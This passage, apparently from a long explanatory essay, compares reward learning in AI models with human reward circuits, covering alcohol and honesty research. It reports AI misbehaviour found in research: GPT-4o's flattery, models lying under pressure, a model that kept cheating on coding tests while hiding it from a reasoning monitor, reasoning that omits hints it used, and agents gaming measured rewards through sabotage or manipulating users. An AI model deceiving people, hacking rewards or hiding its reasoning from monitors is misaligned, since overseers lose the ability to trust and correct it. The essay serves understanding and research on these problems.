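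The same experiments show that repairing the reward doesn't always repair the policy. Restarting from the original policy in every round was the most reliable method. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. OpenAI took the safer course when it returned to the earlier GPT-4o instead of trying to train the flattery out of the new version.

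A correction can also be too narrow. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulations of public regulations, patches often closed only the visible exploit, and later exploits could use the same mechanism while looking more compliant. A reward model trained to mark down obvious praise could similarly fail to mark down subtler forms of agreement.

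The raters' preferences may change too. People who are used to praise from a chat assistant might give a plain answer a thumbs-down, and the next reward model would learn from that. OpenAI's accounts contain no evidence that this happened, but in the first one the company admits that it did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

### Alcohol and a gene that makes drinking unpleasant

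Nobody can retrain a drinker's reward circuits on new comparisons, as developers can do with a reward model. Alcohol raises dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, as other addictive drugs do, and our ancestors encountered it long before people brewed it. Matthew Carrigan and colleagues reconstructed ancient versions of a digestive enzyme and found a mutation from about 10 million years ago that made the enzyme roughly 40 times better at breaking down alcohol. They think an ancestor that humans share with chimpanzees and gorillas had begun eating fermenting fruit from the ground. The mutation helps date our ancestors' exposure to alcohol, but it doesn't show when they began to enjoy drinking it.

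Some populations have changed since then. The body turns alcohol into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and an enzyme called ALDH2 then clears the acetaldehyde. In people with a common variant of the ALDH2 gene, the enzyme works poorly or hardly at all, so acetaldehyde builds up within minutes and causes a flushed face, nausea and a racing heart. The variant leaves alcohol's rewarding effect on the brain in place but adds a punishment at about the same time.

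About 36% of East Asians have this reaction, and about 8% of people worldwide carry the variant. Since everyone has two copies of the gene, a variant that makes up 20% of copies is present in 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of people. One common estimate is that the variant arose in central China 2,000 to 3,000 years ago, though its age is uncertain.

Such a change can't happen quickly. Even if each copy of a variant raised the expected number of surviving children by 5%, which would be strong selection, the variant would need about 113 generations, or roughly 3,000 years, to go from one copy in 1,000 to one in five. Researchers don't agree on why the ALDH2 variant spread. Possible reasons include avoiding the harm of heavy drinking and protection against infections.

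The variant is also an imperfect repair. Social pressure can lead carriers to drink despite the unpleasantness, and those who do have a much higher risk of esophageal cancer. Susumu Higuchi and colleagues found that people with one copy of the variant made up 2.5% of Japanese patients with alcoholism in 1979, 8% in 1986 and 13% in 1992. The variant can't have become that much more common in the population in 13 years, so the rise probably came from changes in drinking habits.

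### Medicines that change the effect of a drink

Three drugs intervene at different points.

| Drug | What it does | Effect in trials |
|---|---|---|
| Naltrexone | Blocks receptors for the brain's own opioids, which alcohol releases | One fewer return to heavy drinking for every 11 people treated |
| Disulfiram | Blocks the enzyme that clears acetaldehyde | 0.70 standard deviations in open trials, 0.01 in blinded trials |
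| Semaglutide | Imitates a gut hormone released after eating | Less alcohol drunk in a laboratory session (−0.48, where 0 is no effect) |

The naltrexone figure comes from a 2023 review by Melissa McPheeters and colleagues, which found a number needed to treat of 18 for preventing a return to any drinking. Naltrexone makes drinking less rewarding, so someone who drinks while taking it should gradually learn to value alcohol less. Suppose the learned value of a drink is 5, the pill cuts the reward from 5 to 2, and the learning rate is 0.2. After ten drinks the value is about 2.3. Five more drinks without the pill bring it back to about 4.1. Real learning isn't this regular, but the example shows why a pill that changes the reward may have to be taken for a long time.

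Disulfiram produces much the same reaction to alcohol as the ALDH2 variant. Marilyn Skinner and colleagues pooled 22 trials in 2014 and found a clear benefit only when people knew what they were taking. In a blinded trial, everyone hears that drinking might make them ill, so people on the placebo have the same reason to avoid alcohol as people on the drug. Disulfiram therefore seems to work mostly because patients expect a punishment, which they may never experience.

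The semaglutide trial by Christian Hendershot and colleagues, published in 2025, gave weekly injections of the drug or a placebo for nine weeks to 48 adults with alcohol use disorder who were not seeking treatment. Those who received semaglutide drank less when the researchers offered them alcohol in a laboratory (95% interval for the effect, −0.85 to −0.11). In daily life they reported less craving and fewer drinks per drinking day, but they did not drink on fewer days. The trial was too small and short to show whether the benefit lasts.

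### How fixed the brain's signal is

An evolved circuit's response to alcohol can change a great deal within one life, even though nobody can edit the circuit. In female mice, dopamine neurons respond more strongly to alcohol when the hormone estradiol is high. Adolescent rats are less sensitive than adults to alcohol's sedating and unpleasant effects, so these effects do less to discourage them from drinking more. Repeated heavy drinking also changes the response. People with alcoholism tend to have fewer available dopamine receptors of one type in the striatum, although some may have had fewer before they started drinking.

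Stomach surgery can also affect the risk of alcohol use disorder. Wendy King and colleagues followed nearly 2,000 people who had obesity surgery. In the year before surgery, 7.6% had alcohol use disorder, compared with 9.6% in the second year after it. The increase was concentrated in people who had a gastric bypass, which makes alcohol reach the blood faster.

These changes alter the strength or timing of a response, as salt depletion does in rats, but they don't give the circuits a new standard of what is good. New comparisons can do that for a reward model.

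### Who makes the repair

OpenAI finished the rollback about four days after it finished the release, but it took several months to find the reward behind the goblins. Treatment can change a person's response to alcohol within hours or weeks, and the change lasts as long as the treatment does. A gene takes many generations to change a population's response.

Nobody chose the ALDH2 variant, whereas one company chose both the GPT-4o update and its rollback, for a product with 500 million weekly users. The model had no part in either decision. A drinker has to cooperate with treatment, often every day. A patient can stop taking disulfiram in order to drink, just as a Codex user can remove the instruction about goblins. But someone who expects to be tempted can also take naltrexone beforehand, choosing to weaken a reward they still want.

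Another option is to leave a faulty reward alone and stop the system from learning from it any further. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes considers freezing a future AI system's desires so that mistakes in its reward function can't change them. The system would then have to act on the desires it already had, even where new knowledge made them ambiguous, and those desires might depend partly on what it happened to experience first. Byrnes sees risks both in freezing the desires and in letting the reward keep changing them, and doesn't offer a solution.

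A stable signal is easier to study. Doctors have used disulfiram since the middle of the twentieth century, and what they learned then still applies because the enzyme the drug blocks hasn't changed. Tang's results cover four commercial models, and the next version of any of them could be more or less sycophantic, so developers have to repeat such tests after every update, including small ones. OpenAI had expected the April 2025 update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance.

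## Teaching honesty through social approval and through written principles

GPT-4o pleased its users by endorsing their doubts and impulses instead of telling them the truth. Honesty is generally hard to reward because a friend, rater or program can punish a lie only after noticing it, and an unnoticed lie often brings more reward than the truth. Still, many people tell the truth even when nobody could catch them lying, and developers are trying to get language models to do the same by writing down what honesty requires.

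### Approval that a person only imagines

In Steven Byrnes's sketch of human social instincts, innate circuits make a friend's pleasure feel good. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) calls this approval reward when the friend is also paying attention to the person who feels it. Suppose Zoe asks who broke a cup and her friend admits it. If Zoe is visibly glad of the honesty, her friend gets a reward for having pleased her.

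Learned predictors then extend the reward to times when Zoe is absent. Imagining her reaction produces a weaker version of the reward, so the friend can feel proud of an honest act that nobody saw. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes writes that he would not be surprised if some people thought about how they look to others 10,000 times a day.

He thinks approval reward explains how people stick to long plans. Someone saving for a car gets the car in three months, but feels a little pride each time they put money aside. A reputation for honesty can take years to become useful, so a small immediate reward for each honest act could matter a great deal.

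Approval reward could also give people desires about their own desires. If a person's reward circuits respond to the thought of what friends would say about their motives, that person can want to be someone who doesn't want to lie. Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button when he notices that it has followed a rule. He expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed following the rule.

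All of this is a hypothesis. Nobody has found the groups of cells that Byrnes proposes, and he says he has not worked out every detail of the mechanism. One reader of his posts pointed out that approval reward better explains why people follow a norm than why they punish strangers for breaking it, since punishing wins approval only where people already admire it. Byrnes answered that anger comes first, when someone makes another person's life worse. Onlookers learn that anger shows what a person cares about, so getting angry at liars becomes a way to show that one values honesty.

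The goal also depends on who a person's friends are. Approval reward makes honesty attractive to someone whose friends admire it, but it could also make someone proud of a clever fraud if their friends admire fraud.

### Private rolls of a die

To measure how much people lie when nobody can catch them, economists ask participants to roll a die in private and report the number, then pay them that amount. The researcher can't tell whether any one report is true, but can compare a whole group's reports with what honest rolls would produce. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled 90 studies of this kind, covering 429 versions of the experiment and more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries.

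On average, participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. With a six-sided die that pays 1 euro per point, honest reports would average 3.50 euros and a group that always reported six would get 6.00. A group that took a quarter of the possible gain would average

3.50 + 0.25 × (6.00 − 3.50) ≈ 4.13 euros

If every liar reported a six, this average would mean that a quarter of the group was willing to lie, and about 38% of reports would be sixes instead of 17%. But a larger number of people could produce the same average by telling smaller lies, such as reporting a four after rolling a three. The average therefore measures how much money people passed up, and is a weaker measure of how many lied.

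The pattern held when researchers raised the stakes as much as 500-fold and when participants made the decision repeatedly. The second result is more interesting for theories of reward. Every undetected lie in these experiments earns money, so a learner driven only by money should lie more over time. But people learn to be honest over years, and an experiment could be too short to reveal a slow increase in lying.

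Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments to compare explanations, and concluded that two motives matter most, that people want to be honest and that they want others to see them as honest. Approval reward could produce both. A participant who reports a six may imagine the researcher's suspicion, even though the researcher can't prove anything. But a fear of punishment learned in childhood, a religious belief or plain habit could also keep people honest in private, and the pooled data can't distinguish these causes from Byrnes's circuit.

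### How a written principle becomes a reward

A language model can read a description of honesty before anyone rewards it for being honest. *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) introduced Anthropic's method for using this ability. The model first criticizes and rewrites its own answers using written principles, then trains on the rewritten versions. The next stage uses reward.

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt.
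2. A language model reads one of the principles along with both answers, and estimates the probability that each answer fits the principle better.
3. A reward model trains on these probabilities, which take the place of human choices.
4. The policy trains against the reward model.

If a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, a grader model applying a written honesty principle might put 80% on the frank answer and 20% on the flattering one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model learns to score the frank answer higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points. The policy is trained on the reward model's imitation of the grader's judgments, not on the principle itself, and either network can make mistakes.

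The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 is much longer than the early lists of principles, and much of it explains Anthropic's reasons. Anthropic asks Claude in it to avoid even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing gift. Claude may decline to share an opinion. It may also write a persuasive essay or play a character on request, because neither is a sincere claim. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to write training conversations and to rank possible answers. The company has not published how much weight those rankings carry relative to its other rewards, so outsiders can't tell how much of Claude's honesty comes from the document.

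Written principles and approval reward can conflict. Most people are glad to hear that a friend loves their gift, so approval often teaches white lies. Written principles can set a stricter standard of honesty than their readers follow.

In OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025), a version of GPT-5 first answered a request and then wrote a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions, where it had cut corners and what it was unsure of. A grader rewarded the report only for honesty, and nothing in the report could lower the reward for the answer.

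Separating the reward for honesty from the reward for the task matters because a single reward would discourage confession. In an invented example, a model cheats on a coding task and gets 1 point for the answer, and it can get another for an honest report. If confessing cancels the first point, the model gets 1 point for confessing and 2 for a denial that the grader believes. If the two rewards are separate, confessing brings 2 points, and denial brings 2 only if the grader believes it.

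In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. The researchers attributed most of these failures to confusion. Training improved the confessions only modestly because the model already confessed often. The method does not remove the original misbehavior, but it helps people find it.

### What tests of honesty have found

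A test of honesty has to separate lying from being wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, first uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes. It then puts the model in a situation that rewards saying something else, such as working as a company's spokesperson. An answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts the model's earlier answer. The 30 models in the study lied in roughly 20% to 60% of cases under this pressure, and larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

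OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models, o3 from April and GPT-5 from August, on narrower tests.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a confident answer about an image that the researchers had removed | 86.7% | 9% |
| Deceptive responses in a sample of real conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% |

The 2026 models did worse in SPINE, the pressure test by Tang and colleagues, than that table might suggest. A persistent user often got them to repeat a false claim within five turns. Neither set of results shows which training method helped, because developers change many things between models.

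### Punishing lies and punishing detected lies

Byrnes (2025) argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that better scores on such tests would not settle whether a model is honest. He calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on outward actions and the state of the world, not on what the learner is thinking. Unit tests and reward models that score a finished answer are both behaviorist. Such a reward punishes a lie only when the lie leaves some sign, so the learner gets the same penalties whether its trainers mean "don't lie" or "don't get caught lying".

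A numerical example shows why he expects the second lesson to win. Suppose an honest "I could not finish the task" earns 0.6, while a false claim of success earns 1 if the grader believes it and 0 if the grader detects the lie.

| What the model does | Average reward if the grader can detect 80% of lies | If it can detect 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Always tells the truth | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Always lies | 0.200 | 0.010 |
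| Lies only where the grader can't tell | 0.680 | 0.604 |

If the grader detects a share p of lies, the third policy's advantage over honesty is 0.4 × (1 − p), so better detection shrinks the advantage but removes it only when the grader detects every lie. This result depends on the model being able to tell which lies will pass. A model that can't tell gets an average reward of 1 − p by lying, so honesty does better whenever the grader detects more than 40% of lies.

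Trainers could set traps, giving the model what look like chances to lie without getting caught and punishing it when it takes them. Byrnes thinks developers should do this, but only as a check. He compares the model to a prisoner whom the guards have caught and punished several times for trying to escape. If a riot leaves the front gate open, he will leave, because punishment has taught him which escapes fail but he still wants to get out.

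He also doesn't expect a learner to settle on honesty because it is the simpler rule. Game-playing programs already learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue, so a future system could surely learn that lying is bad except when nobody can detect the lie.

His argument is mainly about a future kind of AI that plans and learns as a brain does. He says it applies less to today's chat models because most of their ability comes from pretraining and their rewards usually cover short tasks. He is more worried about longer training on verifiers, which could gradually weaken the good habits that models pick up from human text.

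In a comment on his post *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes predicted that companies would soon correct o3's dishonesty without any new ideas, because its lies were so blatant. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 fit the prediction, but the argument is hard to test because detected lies could fall if a model lies less or if it lies more carefully. Tests like MASK, which check whether a model contradicts its own earlier answers, can help distinguish these cases, though a model that recognized the test could keep its answers consistent.

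### What pretraining supplies

Training a language model to be honest builds on what it learned in pretraining. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the researchers behind *Catastrophic Goodhart*, who says that pretraining on human text gives models a fairly innate understanding of human values. The article adds that Anthropic's constitution depends on this understanding, since a principle that uses a word like "harmful" can guide a model only if the model knows what the word means.

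A pretrained model has the concepts "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" before it gets any reward, so the order in which a learner would discover them matters less. This weakens one part of Byrnes's case. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he argues that the first is probably no simpler to learn than the second, since both require a model of what the other person believes. He expects a learner to acquire the second one earlier, because other people's annoyance is easy to observe.

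A model can have the concept of honesty without being motivated by it. Pretraining text includes con artists as well as honest witnesses, and a model can imitate either. Byrnes accepts that language models show some of the behavior that approval reward produces in people, because the models learned to write by imitating people. He says he has no view on whether that behavior will last as models become more capable.

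A commenter on the same post thought Byrnes overstates the role of innate instincts. People with ordinary social instincts lived beside slaves for most of history without objecting, and the commenter attributes the change in attitudes largely to culture and deliberate reasoning, whose conclusions people came to feel as their own values. Claude also reasons about unfamiliar moral situations, drawing on human text and its constitution. If the commenter is right, written principles could do for a model some of what moral argument does for people. But people who take up a new moral idea already have circuits that make them care about others' opinions, so the comparison doesn't show that the ideas alone would be enough.

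### Reward as a force that shapes habits

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that we can't infer what a learner wants from what its reward measures. He points out that in common training methods reward only sets the size of an update, so the network need not represent reward at all.

Suppose two models admit that they could not finish a task, one because it was trying to be accurate and the other because it expected the grader to check. The same reward strengthens a different habit in each. A behaviorist reward could therefore still produce an honest model if the model started out mostly honest for good reasons.

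*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) supports the mechanism and shows its drawback. Ariana Azarbal, Turner and colleagues prompted a model to exploit the tests in coding problems, discarded every solution that did so, and trained the model on the remaining honest solutions under a neutral prompt. The trained model exploited tests more often than before. The reasoning behind the honest solutions still dwelt on the tests, and training reinforced that reasoning. Anthropic's finding that coding hacks can lead to broader misalignment also fits the idea that rewarding an act strengthens more than the act itself.

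Byrnes's argument also applies to learners that don't want reward itself. A system that only wanted to write an excellent scientific paper would still find secret computing power useful. The argument does require either that deception succeed often enough in training for reward to reinforce it, or that the system can plan a deception it has never tried. Turner's account gives developers a reason to prevent the first lies, while there are still few to reinforce.

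### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A grader that reads this reasoning has evidence about why a model acted, which a reward based only on behavior lacks. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI used GPT-4o to look for cheating by a more capable model on coding tasks. GPT-4o caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions.

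The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. Cheating fell at first, but with further training the model kept cheating and stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, so the monitor could no longer detect it. The penalty had optimized the reasoning along with the model's other outputs. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers to read a model's reasoning without training against what they find. This keeps bad motives visible but gives up the chance to correct them through reward.

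A model's written reasoning can be incomplete even without such training. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers added a hint to each question. In cases where the model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

On Byrnes's account, approval reward in people comes from predictors that read the cortex directly, so a thought can affect the reward without being put into words. The learner's written reasoning is much easier to alter. Yet people seem to have a mild form of the same problem, since someone who feels bad about a lie can avoid thinking of it as one.

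### Fitting desires to the reward too closely or too loosely

Byrnes calls it over-sculpting when training fits a learner's desires to its reward so closely that the desires take on the reward's mistakes. Under-sculpting is the opposite problem, in which training stops early and the learner keeps whatever desires it had formed by then.

In an invented example, early training has given a model a value of −1 for shading the truth where nobody can check. Each undetected lie brings a reward of 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. After n such lies the value is

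1 − 2 × 0.9ⁿ

The model's value for lying is still −0.46 after three lies but turns positive after seven. Stopping the updates after three would keep the model averse to lying. But if early training had happened to give it a value of +0.5 for flattery, stopping would preserve that too, and later penalties could not remove it.

Byrnes thinks ordinary early stopping doesn't solve this. It works in statistics when the simple pattern a model learns first is the true one, but a learner might acquire "don't get caught" before honesty. He is more hopeful about stopping some updates and allowing others, as he believes the brain does. In his example, an all-powerful being offers a person a button. Pressing it would destroy a planet of peaceful aliens whom nobody will ever meet, and in return the person's spouse would get a bubble tea. Most people would refuse because the thought of the aliens suffering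 is itself unpleasant. The predictor behind that feeling learns when other people are present and keeps working, unchanged, when they are not.

The same arrangement could explain why undetected lies don't gradually make people less honest. A participant who falsely reports a six in private sees nobody react, so the predictor of other people's disapproval gets no training signal that lying is acceptable. This explanation extends the theory to die-roll results that researchers collected for other reasons.

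Fixed desires become hard to apply when circumstances change, because the concepts behind them are fuzzy. For example, an assistant that learned honesty in conversations might have to decide whether it deceives a reader by choosing which of 10,000 true facts to put in a summary. Byrnes expects a person in a new situation to think it over and consult their social instincts again. An AI system without those instincts would have only the concept, and might extend it in a way that surprises everyone. He has a strong hunch about this but no crisp argument, and some other researchers expect milder errors.

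### Rewards from measured consequences

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who helped invent temporal difference learning, want to rely less on human judgment. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that raters usually judge an action before anyone knows how it turned out, so a system can't discover good ideas that its raters fail to appreciate. They propose rewards based on measured results, such as exam scores, error rates or carbon dioxide levels. To help a user get fit, a network could combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken into a reward, and adjust the mixture over time based on the user's satisfaction. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* explains that people could still give feedback on consequences, such as how a cake tastes.

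Grounded rewards suit one part of honesty well. Forecasters have long used a score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, which in one form is

score = 1 − (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model believes that a project has a 70% chance of succeeding.

| Forecast it gives | Average score it can expect |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 |
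| 70% | 0.79 |
| 100% | 0.70 |

The honest forecast gets the best expected score, whatever the user hoped to hear. For a belief q and a forecast p, the expected score changes with p at a rate of 2(q − p), which is zero only when the forecast equals the belief. No rater has to notice a lie, because the forecast is scored against what actually happens. The method doesn't work for claims that no event will ever settle, such as whether the model really likes a poem.

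Byrnes replies in the same *Era of Experience* post that a capable agent would pursue the measurement itself. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could attach the step tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise without end. Feedback on satisfaction doesn't fix this, since the agent could coerce or manipulate the user into reporting satisfaction. The forecasting score has a similar weakness once the forecaster can act. A model that predicted with certainty that the project would fail, and then sabotaged it, would score 1 instead of 0.79 without stating a falsehood.

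Engineers can correct crude versions of these tricks by watching the agent and changing the reward. Byrnes expects this to work for years, but to fail once an agent plans well enough to anticipate the correction and hide what it is doing. Nobody has built such an agent on Silver and Sutton's plan, so his reply is based on reasoning about what a strong planner would do and on smaller cases, such as the boat that circled for power-ups.

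Byrnes also doubts that honest behavior learned because it is rewarded would extend to situations where it isn't. Someone without social instincts who sees a man waiting in line for ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but feels no pull to wait in line as others do. Byrnes thinks most people feel that pull because their reward function includes it. He is working on copying that part of the human reward function into a machine, but says nobody yet knows how it works.
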